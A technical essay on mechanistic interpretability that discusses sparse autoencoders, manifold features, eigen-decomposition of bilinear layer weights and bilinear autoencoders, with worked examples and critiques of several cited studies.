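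With block sparsity, each block supplies a subspace, but researchers still have to examine how the activations are arranged inside it to tell whether they form a curve. Fel and colleagues derive block sparsity from a model in which each active feature fills a ball in its subspace evenly, so the method doesn't favour a circle over a filled disc. Two independent properties that usually occur together, such as latitude and longitude, could also end up in one block.

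### Where the two views predict different results

Low reconstruction error and a circle in a plot of feature strengths are both compatible with either view. A better test would be to count the dimensions that a group of local directions spans. An SAE might cover a quantity with many values, such as character count, with 30 directions. If these are atomic, they should span 30 dimensions, and no weighted sum of them should come close to cancelling out. If they tile a curve that lies almost entirely in six dimensions, most of them should be nearly redundant. Days of the week would make a poor test because seven points span at most seven dimensions, and a rippled curve through them may span nearly as many.

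Another test is to train larger dictionaries. The atomic view predicts that features on a curve will eventually stop dividing and keep their positions as the SAE grows. If the SAE is tiling a continuous shape, the pieces should become narrower and shift position. This comparison requires setting sparsity carefully. Peng and colleagues found that a feature for words beginning with "a" became less complete as their SAEs grew, then recovered in the largest ones. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use more active features, so splitting alone doesn't show that a feature is part of a manifold.

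Researchers could also train a dictionary on only part of the range, for example by leaving out all tokens between the 60th and 70th characters of a line. If each value has its own atomic direction, the directions for the omitted values should lie partly outside the subspace learned from the other values, and the dictionary should reconstruct them poorly. If all the values instead lie on one curve in a few dimensions, a block trained on the rest of the curve should reconstruct the missing stretch well.

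The two views differ on how later layers treat many values at once. A layer that reads separate directions could move the direction for 20 characters by one amount and the direction for 90 by another, and the model would have to learn each amount. If the layer uses the curve instead, a single linear map fitted to some of the values should correctly predict where the weights send the others.

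## Reading quadratic structure from the weights of a bilinear layer

Each output of a bilinear layer is a quadratic form whose coefficients come directly from the weights. This gives a simple formula for what the layer computes on any input, which layers with ReLUs or similar functions lack. The formula helps in checking whether the layer applies one rule to a whole curve.

### How ReLU hides the computation

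In a ReLU layer, the weights W turn the input x into a list of sums, Wx, one for each neuron, and the ReLU replaces the negative sums with zero. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, writes the result as m(x) ⊙ Wx, where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and m(x) contains a 1 for each positive sum and a 0 for each of the others. For any fixed pattern of ones and zeros, the layer is a linear map, which is easy to analyse. But the only general way to find the pattern for an input is to run the input through the layer and see which sums are positive. A layer with h neurons can have up to 2^h patterns, each with its own linear map.

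A neuron that computes ReLU(x − y) has a weight of 1 on x. At the input (3, 1), raising x by one raises the output from 2 to 3, but at (1, 3) the same change leaves the output at 0. So we can't tell from the weight alone how x affects the output.

A bilinear layer replaces the on/off pattern with a second linear map and computes (Wx) ⊙ (Vx). One neuron might compute (x − y)(x + y) = x² − y². The effect of x still depends on the input because the function is curved, but the same formula holds everywhere. Sharkey points out that the layer's outputs are sums of pairwise interactions between input features. In a ReLU layer, all the active features can affect whether a neuron is on, so their interactions don't separate into pairs.

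Many current language models use gated linear units, which compute (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx) with a nonlinear function σ. Removing σ gives a bilinear layer. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU, a popular gated unit, in a six-layer language model with about 30 million parameters. After the same number of passes through the training data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. After the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Bilinear layers therefore increased the loss only slightly at this scale.

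An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes two obstacles that superposition creates even when the nonlinearity is removed. Single neurons take part in several computations, and weights that connect features can interfere because the features share a limited number of dimensions. Bilinear layers largely solve the first problem, because their algebra lets us add up the neurons and study the total, but they don't solve interference.

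### The interaction matrix

Take one neuron of a bilinear layer, and let r be its row of W and s its row of V. Its output is

(r · x)(s · x) = x^T (r s^T) x,

where r s^T is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is rᵢsⱼ. This entry is the coefficient of the product xᵢxⱼ. For example, if r = (1, 2) and s = (3, 1), the neuron computes (x + 2y)(3x + y) = 3x² + 7xy + 2y², and r s^T has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2).

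The 7 in this formula is the sum of the two off-diagonal entries, 1 and 6. Splitting it as 3.5 and 3.5 gives the same function. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric matrix and an antisymmetric one, whose entries change sign when we swap rows and columns. In the example, the symmetric part has rows (3, 3.5) and (3.5, 2), and the antisymmetric part has rows (0, −2.5) and (2.5, 0). The antisymmetric part contributes −2.5xy + 2.5xy = 0 for every input, because the same input vector multiplies the matrix on both sides, so only the symmetric part affects the function.

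An MLP usually combines its neurons through a matrix of output weights. To get the interaction matrix Q for an output direction u, we multiply each neuron's matrix by that neuron's output weight along u, add the results and keep the symmetric part. The output along u is then x^T Q x. Stacking the interaction matrices for all the output coordinates gives a three-dimensional array called the bilinear tensor, which describes the layer completely.

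Many choices of W and V give the same Q. For instance, doubling r and halving s doesn't change what the layer computes. Q is therefore better to study than the separate weights, because the layer's function determines Q uniquely.

If the layer has biases, it computes (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c), which contains linear and constant terms as well as quadratic ones. The same algebra works if we add a coordinate to x that always equals 1. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because this did not harm performance.

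Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the eigenvectors of Q, scaled to length one, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on their eigenvalues. In these coordinates, the output has no mixed products:

x^T Q x = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each term depends on the input's component along one eigenvector, and the sign of the eigenvalue determines whether the term raises or lowers the output. Keeping only the terms with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value gives the best approximation to Q for that number of terms. If a few eigenvalues are much larger in absolute value than the rest, their eigenvectors explain most of what the layer does for that output.

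A single neuron contributes at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue, because

(r · x)(s · x) = ¼((r + s) · x)² − ¼((r − s) · x)².

A bilinear layer needs at least two neurons to compute squared distance from the origin of a plane. Examining neurons one at a time would therefore miss a quadratic form with circular level sets, even if the network computes it exactly.

### Three starting points

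Pearce and colleagues describe three ways to analyse a bilinear layer, depending on what the researcher already knows.

| Known in advance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input features and output features | f^T Q g for each pair of input features f and g | The strength of each interaction |
| Output features only | Eigenvectors of Q | The input directions that matter most for that output |
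| Neither | Higher-order singular value decomposition | The main output directions, each with an interaction matrix |

If both sets of features are known, we can express the tensor in terms of them. Suppose an input contains feature f with strength p and feature g with strength q. The output is then

p² f^T Q f + 2pq f^T Q g + q² g^T Q g.

The middle term is the interaction between the features, and the other two are each feature's individual effect. Only features that are active in a given text contribute. If the features come from SAEs, the analysis also depends on the data used to train the SAEs.

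If only an output direction is known, we calculate its interaction matrix and find the eigenvectors. In a shallow model, the output direction can come from the last weight matrix, which has a direction for each class or token, so the whole analysis uses only model weights. In a deeper model, the interesting outputs of a middle layer usually aren't labeled by class or token, and Pearce and colleagues again rely on SAEs.

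Without either set of features, we can still flatten each interaction matrix into a row and stack the rows into a table. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the table has 512 rows of 262,144 numbers. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then finds the combinations of rows that account for as much of the table as possible. Each combination is an output direction with its own interaction matrix, whose eigenvectors we can compute. However, a direction that accounts for a large part of the weights may have little effect for typical inputs.

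### Results on images

Pearce and colleagues tested their methods on small image classifiers with a single bilinear layer. For handwritten digits, they used the output weights to find an interaction matrix for each digit, then displayed its eigenvectors as images. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors respond to different positions of the top horizontal stroke, and the next two respond to the lower part. Negative eigenvectors tend to detect signs of another digit, such as an upward curve where the top stroke of a 5 should be.

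A few eigenvectors are enough to classify the digits. In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept ten eigenvectors per digit in a 300-dimensional model, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. In the later paper, keeping a handful per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

The leading eigenvectors are also similar across training runs. For models of the same size, the top eigenvector had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs, with higher values in larger models. Similarity was lower between models of very different sizes. The earlier paper found values of 0.5 to 0.6 for the leading eigenvectors when comparing models with 30 and 300 dimensions. This similarity makes it unlikely that the patterns are accidents of one training run, although it doesn't show that each pattern represents a single feature.

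One eigenvector can be misleading on its own. In the earlier paper, the three images that most strongly activated the leading positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The leading negative eigenvector responds to a horizontal line in the middle of the image, so it probably cancels the response to 4s. Someone who looked only at the positive eigenvector might conclude that the model confuses 1s and 4s.

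The researchers also used the eigenvectors to construct patterns that, when added to an image, push the model toward a chosen wrong digit. Constructing these patterns required no training or forward passes. For a model trained with noisy images, they reduced accuracy more than the same patterns with their pixels shuffled. For a model trained without noise, the eigenvectors had large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Patterns confined to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images were enough to disrupt this model.

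Higher-order SVD was less informative. The most important output direction roughly separated digits with a strong vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a strong horizontal line, especially 5. Pearce and colleagues did not find this much easier to interpret than analysing each digit separately, though they expect the method to be more useful with many classes.

#### Recovering a known rule

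Recovering a rule that researchers know in advance is a better test of the method. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, had set a challenge involving an image classifier with a hidden labelling rule. The classifier answered "True" if an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative, and "False" otherwise. Others had solved the challenge, but they needed the dataset and a hint.

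The eigenvector method doesn't work on the original network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same rule. They subtracted the "False" output direction from the "True" one and decomposed the resulting interaction matrix. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the rest were close to zero. The eigenvector for the large eigenvalue measures an input's similarity to the target image. The output depends on the square of this similarity, so it is large for both the target and its negative.

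This result shows that eigenvectors can recover the actual computation, but the rule suits the method unusually well because it treats a pattern and its opposite alike, as squaring does. Even so, the model needed biases to learn the threshold between "True" and "False".

### Results on language models

Words can serve as known features in a model with only one layer. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues used only the weights of a one-layer language model trained on children's stories to find pairs of earlier and current tokens that predict a quotation mark. For one attention head, 99 of the 100 strongest pairs combined a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or a colon.

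The eigenvectors for predicting "swim" were less clear-cut. One responded to aquatic animals, but the leading positive eigenvector responded both to phrases like "love to" and to putting on clothes, probably because "swim" can begin "swimsuit".

#### The negation circuit

The six-layer model in the later paper contains a small circuit that reverses sentiment after a negation. Two SAE features at the output of layer 4 respond to words such as "not" and "never". One makes positive words like "good" more likely to come next, and the other does the same for negative words like "bad". Their directions are nearly opposite (cosine similarity −0.975).

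Pearce and colleagues examined the feature that promotes positive words. Its strongest interactions are between input features for negation and input features that promote negative words. Neither type has much effect alone, so the circuit works like a logical AND. The interaction matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66.

An AND of two features explains this pair of eigenvalues. Let p be the strength of negation and q the strength of negative sentiment, and suppose that their directions are perpendicular. If the output is their product times a constant c, then

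cpq = (c/2)((p + q)/√2)² − (c/2)((p − q)/√2)².

The two eigenvalues are equal and opposite, and the eigenvectors point halfway between the features. With the measured eigenvalues, negation alone (p = 1, q = 0) gives 0.31 − 0.33 = −0.02. When both features have strength 1, the output is 1.24.

The example also shows why eigenvectors are not necessarily features. Dooms and colleagues describe a difference of two squares as a detector for one direction and not another, which is correct in the eigenvector coordinates. In terms of negation and sentiment, the same function is a simple AND. Its level sets are hyperbolas, but there is no evidence that the model's activations lie along a hyperbola.

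The two eigenvectors only partly account for the feature. The output calculated from them had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or 0.76 on only the inputs where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this circuit because it was a good example.

#### Approximating many output features

To find out whether other features are similarly simple, they tested SAE features about two thirds of the way through three language models, the largest with 335 million parameters. For each feature, they used only inputs on which it was active. The average correlation between a feature's activation and its approximation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75.

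These figures depend on the SAE as well as the language model. In a separate experiment, Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs with larger dictionaries for different lengths of time on a layer of the largest model. Training 16 times as long raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while the SAE's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The language model's weights did not change, so a poor correlation may mean that the SAE has found poor output features rather than that the layer's computation is complicated.

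### A worked example with angles

None of these results involves a curve. To see how a manifold might appear in an interaction matrix, suppose a layer receives two angles, a and b, as points on two circles. Its input is x = (cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b), and one of its outputs is cos(a + b). The clock algorithm for addition uses this operation.

Since cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, the output is x₁x₃ − x₂x₄. Splitting each product evenly between its two entries gives the interaction matrix:

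| | cos a | sin a | cos b | sin b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cos a** | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **sin a** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| **cos b** | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **sin b** | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0, 1, 0) gives (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0), so (1, 0, 1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1/2. The same calculation for the other vectors below gives the remaining eigenvalues, 1/2, −1/2 and −1/2.

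| Eigenvalue | A pair of eigenvectors | Squared length of x in their plane |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2 | 1 + cos(a + b) |
| −1/2 | (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2 | 1 − cos(a + b) |

Multiplying the squared lengths by their eigenvalues and adding the results gives cos(a + b), as it should.

As with any repeated eigenvalue, the matrix determines only the planes. For example, (0.8, 0.6, 0.8, −0.6)/√2 is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1/2. A computer program will return some perpendicular pair, but the choice of pair is arbitrary, so the vectors should not be interpreted separately.

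The repeated eigenvalues come from a rotational symmetry in the layer's computation. If we increase a by an angle θ and decrease b by θ, the input rotates by θ within each plane, but the sum and the output don't change. If the two eigenvalues in a plane were different, this rotation would generally change the output. Repeated eigenvalues are therefore a clue that a layer has this kind of symmetry.

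An interaction matrix can suggest that a layer adds angles, but it can't establish this, because unrelated features can produce the same matrix. Suppose the four coordinates in x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ are the strengths of four unrelated features instead of the coordinates of two circles. The output then rises when features 1 and 3 occur together and falls when features 2 and 4 do. This layer contains two AND circuits of equal strength, and its interaction matrix is the same as the one for adding angles. The two cases differ only in their inputs; for angles, x₁² + x₂² and x₃² + x₄² always equal 1.

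In a trained network, the eigenvalues will rarely be exactly equal. If they are 0.51 and 0.49, the individual eigenvectors are unique, but small errors in the weights can rotate them a long way within the plane. The plane is much more stable because the other eigenvalues are far from these two. Near-equality among small eigenvalues is uninformative. If 500 of them lie between −0.1 and 0.1, neighbouring values differ by only about 0.0004 on average.

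#### Where the circles are

The circle for a lies in the plane of the first two coordinates and the circle for b in the plane of the last two. Both eigenspaces mix all four coordinates, so even in this ideal example neither eigenspace contains either circle. If a and b vary independently, projecting the inputs onto the plane with eigenvalue 1/2 gives a filled disc of radius √2. A researcher would see a circle there only by selecting inputs with the same value of a + b.

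A second output gives enough information to find the right planes. Suppose the layer also computes sin(a + b), which equals x₂x₃ + x₁x₄. For any input, the squares of the two outputs add up to (x₁² + x₂²)(x₃² + x₄²), so both outputs are zero exactly when x₁ = x₂ = 0 or x₃ = x₄ = 0. The first condition defines the plane that contains the circle for b, and the second defines the plane that contains the circle for a.

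Higher-order SVD has the same ambiguity for outputs that eigenvectors have for inputs. The interaction matrices for cos(a + b) and sin(a + b) have equal size and no overlapping entries, so their singular values are equal. The SVD can therefore return any perpendicular pair of mixtures, such as cos(a + b − 30°) and sin(a + b − 30°), and only the plane they span is meaningful.

### What a quadratic form leaves undetermined

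A quadratic form has the same value at x and −x, so it can't distinguish noon from midnight if a model places them opposite each other on a circle centred on the origin. This ambiguity doesn't matter if the activations never include both a point and its negative, as when the circle's centre is far from the origin. Biases can also remove the ambiguity by adding linear terms.

The value of a quadratic form doesn't identify a position along its level set. For example, u² + v² is the squared distance from the origin, so it equals 1 everywhere on the unit circle. If a model represents the days of the week as points on that circle, this form can detect that a day is present but not which day it is. To read the day, the model needs other outputs that vary around the circle.

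The weights also do not show which part of a level set the data occupy, if any. The interaction matrix would be the same whether the activations covered a whole circle, a short arc, seven separate points or the entire plane.

A single equation is usually not enough to define a curve. In three dimensions, x² + y² = 1 defines an infinitely long cylinder, because z can take any value. Adding a second equation, z² = 0, restricts the points to a circle. If the circle is at z = 2 instead, the corresponding equation z² = 4 gives two circles, at z = 2 and z = −2, because squaring again discards the sign. Removing the extra circle requires a linear term.

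Each new equation typically removes one dimension, so a curve in an activation space of 3,000 dimensions needs about 2,999 equations. The two-frequency curve for the days of the week, (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t), needs three equations within its own four dimensions. In coordinates u₁ to u₄, these equations are u₁² + u₂² = 1, u₃ = u₁² − u₂² and u₄ = 2u₁u₂. The last two have linear terms, so a bilinear layer would need biases to express them.

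A layer with many outputs provides many quadratic forms, but its weights don't indicate which forms belong together or what value each should take. The weights do provide candidates, which are planes or other small subspaces that strongly affect an output and sometimes show signs of a symmetry. Finding a manifold in one of these subspaces requires knowing where the activations are.

### Curves found in weights so far

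No published study appears to have found a named curved feature, such as the circle of weekdays, using only a language model's MLP weights. Gurnee and colleagues came close using attention weights in the line-breaking model, but they had first found the curves from activations.

The weights of small networks trained on modular addition can reveal a circle. These networks add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by n. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives an explicit solution in which the first-layer weights are cosine waves over the possible inputs, with suitably chosen phases. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) matched each singular vector of a trained network's output weights to a specific frequency.

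A circle is visible in such weights because the possible inputs are known. If the network has a separate input for each number from 0 to 96, its weights contain an entry for each. Plotting a cosine wave against the matching sine wave then places the 97 numbers around a circle, without recording any activations. A language model's embedding table similarly stores a vector for every token, so it could contain a visible curve. A middle layer has no comparable list of possible inputs.

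Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, compared bilinear and ordinary networks on addition with n = 97. For each answer, they tabulated the network's scores for every pair of inputs and used entropy to measure how many waves the table contained. A table with scores only for the correct pairs has an entropy of log 97, or about 4.57. Tables from the bilinear networks had an entropy of about 3.5, while those from networks with ReLU or sigmoid functions had less than 2.

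An entropy of 3.5 corresponds to about 33 equally strong waves, only a third of the 97 in the ideal table, so Nema and colleagues' conclusion that 3.5 is close to the ideal is doubtful. They also take the lower values as a sign that the networks memorized a few isolated frequencies, which is doubtful because a network doesn't need all 97 waves. A single wave, cos(2π(a + b − k)/97), is highest when k is the correct answer, though only by 0.002. A network with a few frequencies may therefore have found a compact solution.

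The closest result for a named feature in a language model comes from Dooms and Gauderis (2025). In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, they found a subspace in which the first digits of years form an off-centre circle. They extracted the subspace solely from weights, but those weights belonged to an autoencoder they had trained on the language model's activations, not to the language model itself. The circle appeared only when they projected inputs onto the subspace.

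## Bilinear autoencoders

Most language models have no purely bilinear layers, so researchers can't read quadratic forms directly from their MLP weights. They can instead train a second network whose outputs are quadratic forms of the model's activations. Dooms and Gauderis used such a network, the bilinear autoencoder, in October 2025, and Dooms and colleagues developed it further in May 2026. It is designed to find subspaces that may contain curved features, without researchers having to name those features first.

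### Reconstructing products of coordinates

While an SAE reconstructs the activation x, a bilinear autoencoder reconstructs the matrix xx^T, whose entry in row i and column j is xᵢxⱼ. For x = (3, 1), this matrix has rows (9, 3) and (3, 1). Replacing x with xx^T is called lifting. It turns a quadratic problem into a linear one, because x^T W x is the sum of the entries of W, each multiplied by the matching entry of xx^T.

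Each output of the encoder, or latent, has its own symmetric matrix Wᵢ and the value zᵢ = x^T Wᵢ x. The decoder multiplies each matrix by its latent's value and adds the results:

X̂ = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z_kW_k

The encoder and decoder are tied, meaning they use the same matrices. In both papers, using separate decoder weights made almost no difference to the results.

Suppose W₁ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and W₂ has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). For x = (3, 1), the latents have values 9 and 1. The decoder returns the rows (9, 0) and (0, 1), which lack the two 3s in xxᵀ. A third latent, with rows (0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0), has value 4.24 and supplies both.

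Three latents are therefore enough in two dimensions. In d dimensions, a symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, or 524,800 for d = 1,024, so a dictionary of 8,192 latents spans at most 1.6% of the dimensions of this space. Without a sparsity penalty, an ordinary autoencoder with 8,192 latents could copy the 1,024 coordinates of x, but a bilinear autoencoder with as many latents can keep only some of the products.

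Without a sparsity penalty or constraints on the matrices, this selection is a form of PCA. The autoencoder is linear in xx^T, so its best reconstruction with k latents keeps the k directions along which xx^T is largest on average. Rotating these directions within their span does not change the reconstruction, so only the penalty and the constraints determine how the autoencoder divides that space into individual latents.

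### Training without the lifted matrix

For d = 1,024, the matrix xx^T has over a million entries for every token. The training procedure avoids building it by expanding the squared error:

‖X̂ − xx^T‖² = Σ Kᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ − 2Σ zᵢ² + ‖x‖⁴

Here Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of Wᵢ and Wⱼ, and the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The middle term is simple because the decoder is tied, so the inner product of Wᵢ and xx^T is zᵢ. In the example with two latents, K is the identity matrix and the formula gives 82 − 164 + 100 = 18, which is the sum of the squares of the two missing 3s.

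K also takes little computation. The autoencoder builds its matrices from products of two vectors, l r^T, and the inner product of two such matrices is (l₁ · l₂)(r₁ · r₂). This resembles the kernel trick, which obtains inner products in a large space without constructing the vectors in it. Computing time still grows with the square of the number of latents, but processing K in blocks saves memory. Dooms and colleagues needed about 15 minutes per autoencoder on one consumer graphics card.

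### A sparsity penalty that ignores scale

A penalty on the size of the latents would encourage the autoencoder to shrink them all. Dooms and his co-authors instead use a measure of density that doesn't change when all the values double. For a latent's values z on n tokens, the density is

(‖z − b‖₁ / ‖z − b‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares. The 2026 version learns an offset b for each latent. With four tokens and b = 0, the values (8, 0, 0, 0) have density 0, (4, 3, 0, 0) have density 0.4, and (2, 2, 2, 2) have density 1. With b = 5, the values (5, 5, 5, 9) also have density 0. A latent therefore counts as sparse if it has nearly the same value on most tokens, even if that value isn't zero.

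The training loss is the reconstruction error plus α times the density. Bilinear latents have no threshold, so they are rarely exactly zero, but they can still be selective. For a latent that responds to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "its", 99% of 128,000 sampled values were below 0.00002.

In the 2025 experiments, raising α from 0 to 0.1 lowered the density from 0.6 to 0.2 without increasing the reconstruction error. The initial density of 0.6 shows little sparsity, because the product of two independent Gaussian variables has a density of about 0.64. The drop to 0.2 is better evidence that the activations can be described sparsely using products.

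### Three kinds of latent

Dooms and colleagues propose three nested hypotheses. Under each, xx^T is a sparse sum of symmetric matrices, but the allowed matrices differ. The table lists the region where each kind of latent exceeds a positive threshold.

| Latent | Value | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-one | A squared projection, (w · x)² | Two opposite half-spaces, with a slab between them |
| Composite | A weighted sum of a few squared projections | Outside an ellipsoid, or on one side of a hyperboloid |
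| Unconstrained quadratic | Any quadratic form | One side of any quadric surface centred on the origin |

They treat these hypotheses as working assumptions that guide the design of an autoencoder, and use experiments to judge how well each one fits.

They also list paraboloids among the possible shapes. A quadratic form without linear terms can't have a paraboloid as a level set, but a flat slice through a level set can be a paraboloid. For example, the slice of u² − vw = 0 at w = 1 is the parabola v = u². If all the activations share a large constant component, they lie near such a slice, and that component acts as a bias.

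The tested rank-one autoencoder was more flexible than its hypothesis. Its pseudocode uses separate vectors l and r for each latent, so a latent can have one positive and one negative eigenvalue. Dooms and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such a latent is a composite of two squares.

#### How much of a circle one latent keeps

Bhalla and colleagues showed that SAEs spread manifolds over many directions, and called for dictionaries that treat geometric objects as basic units. Dooms and colleagues present composite latents as an answer, and argue that a circle needs only one of rank two. One such latent is enough to represent the plane in which the circle lies, but not the position on the circle.

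For a point x = (cos t, sin t), the latent whose matrix has rows (0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71) has the value 0.71 for every t, so the decoder always returns the matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). This output lacks half of the squared norm of xx^T and doesn't depend on the point's position. To recover the rest, the autoencoder needs two more latents, with values proportional to cos 2t and sin 2t. In the compact capture that Bhalla and colleagues describe, by contrast, the strengths of the active directions give the position.

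Dooms and colleagues also argue that adding linear latents gains nothing, because the sum of two linear functions only detects another half-space. This is true before an SAE applies its ReLU, but not afterwards. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, which is large on both sides of zero. The advantage of quadratic latents is instead that their sum is another quadratic form, so one can still calculate its eigenvectors.

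### From latents to a picture

Dooms and Gauderis first trained an autoencoder with 16,384 simple latents and then looked for groups among them. The procedure had five steps:

1. Pass the latents through a matrix D with only 2,048 outputs, so that latents have to share outputs.
2. Calculate D^T D, which contains the strength of the interaction between each pair of latents.
3. Raise the entries in each latent's row to the fourth power and calculate the row's density. A high density means that the latent has several partners of similar strength.
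4. Take the ten largest entries in a promising row and add the corresponding matrices, weighted by those entries.
5. Calculate the eigenvectors of the result and keep the three with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value.

The fourth power suppresses weak interactions. Entries of 1, 0.9 and 0.3, for instance, become 1, 0.66 and 0.008.

The 2026 version learns the groups during training. It has 16,384 basic units and 8,192 latents, with a mixing matrix C that sets how much each unit contributes to each latent. Only 0.1% of the entries in C may be nonzero, which allows about 16 units per latent on average. The limit applies to the whole matrix, so some latents can use many more units than others. Training gradually removes entries during its first half and keeps the remaining pattern fixed for its last 20%. The leading eigenvectors of each latent then give its subspace, without a separate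 search for groups.

Both procedures end with three perpendicular vectors, but to see a shape, researchers have to run the language model on text and project its activations onto those vectors. For the 2025 plots, Dooms and Gauderis used the 64,000 inputs with the highest activations out of 256,000. They argue that any visible structure must be present in the original activations because the projection is linear.

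The selection can nevertheless create a ring. Suppose the activations form a Gaussian cloud in a plane, and the latent measures squared distance from the centre. Keeping the top quarter leaves an empty disc with a radius of 1.67 standard deviations, so the plot would show a ring even though the cloud has no hole. Dooms and Gauderis warn of a similar problem, an "illusory gap" where the weak activations should be. An orderly arrangement of meanings around the ring is better evidence, because this kind of selection wouldn't produce it.

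The online viewer that accompanies the 2026 paper also oversamples tokens with strong activations. It samples from about 8 million tokens with weights roughly proportional to the fourth power of the activation, so a token with twice the activation is about 16 times as likely to appear. The density of points in the plot therefore does not match the density in the data.

### Results on Qwen3.5-0.8B

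Dooms and colleagues trained their autoencoders, each with 8,192 latents, on 1,024-dimensional activations from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba. They report using about 8 million training tokens, but the batch size, sequence length and number of steps they list multiply to 16.8 million.

#### Reconstruction

In every even-numbered layer, the unconstrained latents had the lowest error, followed by composite latents and then rank-one latents. Results on Gemma-3-1B were similar. On Llama-3.2-1B, both the bilinear autoencoders and the SAE used for comparison had much higher errors. Llama's activations have twice as many dimensions, so the lifted space is four times as large.

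Each kind of latent is a special case of the next, so the more flexible kinds should do at least as well on any data. Dooms and colleagues nonetheless take the order of the errors as evidence that composite latents capture structure that rank-one latents miss. They also interpret the gap between composite and unconstrained latents as evidence that meaningful manifolds span many dimensions, but an unconstrained latent can combine any products that tend to occur together, whether or not they belong to one feature.

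The 2025 paper has a somewhat stronger result. Adding the bottleneck D reduced the error in all but the first layers, even though it cut the number of outputs from 16,384 to 2,048. Dooms and Gauderis concluded that composites describe activations better than separate latents do. However, D also doubles the number of weights and lets the autoencoder correct for overlap between its latents, which could explain part of the improvement.

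An SAE's error must be converted before it can be compared with these errors, because the SAE reconstructs x rather than xx^T. If x and the SAE's reconstruction x̂ both have length one and the squared distance between them is s, the squared distance between xx^T and x̂x̂^T is 2s − s²/2. For example, an SAE error of 0.1 becomes 0.195. Dooms and colleagues use an exact version of this conversion that also allows for differences in length. After the conversion, the bilinear autoencoders have a lower error than the SAE in most layers.

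The correction puts the errors on the same scale, but the comparison is still unfair. The SAE was trained to reconstruct x, while the bilinear autoencoders were trained on the lifted error itself. The SAE uses only 32 latents per token, whereas a bilinear autoencoder can use all 8,192. When Dooms and Gauderis kept only the largest bilinear latents for each token, they needed more than 500 to reach a competitive error. The results therefore don't show that bilinear autoencoders give a shorter description of the activations.

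#### How many dimensions the latents use

In layer 18, five dimensions account for most of a typical composite latent, and many latents are close to one-dimensional. Unconstrained latents use nearly all the available dimensions. Dooms and colleagues conclude that multi-dimensional geometry is common, and that low-dimensional structure doesn't emerge unless training requires it.

The second conclusion weakens the first. An average composite latent combines about 16 units, each of rank one or two, so its rank can't be much more than 32. This constraint makes low rank likely whatever the data contain, though it does not force the rank down to five. Training the same autoencoder on random vectors with the same covariance as the activations would show how much of the result comes from the constraint. In 2025, Dooms and Gauderis used random inputs to estimate the best achievable reconstruction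 error, and their autoencoders beat that baseline with up to 64 latents per input dimension. This is evidence of some structure in the activations, but not of low-dimensional features.

A latent's rank does not distinguish a single circular feature from two unrelated directions. In Dooms and Gauderis's 2025 paper, one of the first four latents responded both to words like "global" and "international" and to words like "believe" and "feel". They suspected that the two groups merely shared a subspace.

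#### Four geometric patterns

Dooms and colleagues describe four common patterns in the viewer, which uses an autoencoder trained for longer, on about 64 million tokens.

| Pattern | Arrangement of the activations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cone | Along a line or within a cone | Specific years; the token "c" |
| Cluster | In separate groups | References to the USA, with a small cluster for each token in "U.S."; "said" in different contexts |
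| Interpolation | Between other concepts | "Drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol; "de" in names, between the "of" in "Joan of Arc" and unrelated uses of "de" |
| Subset | Positive for one meaning and negative for another | "For" in "for example" and in other contexts; "in" before a time or a place |

Only interpolation closely resembles a manifold feature. Clusters and subsets could consist of several ordinary directions, and a cone could be a single direction with some noise. None of the examples is a closed loop like the circle of weekdays.

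The descriptions of years also vary. The 2025 paper reports an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year, while the 2026 paper describes its latent for years as a set of superposed linear subspaces. Slides from May 2026 by Dooms and colleagues show years on a curve. The plots may come from different latents and models, so these descriptions don't necessarily conflict, but they don't establish a single shape for years.

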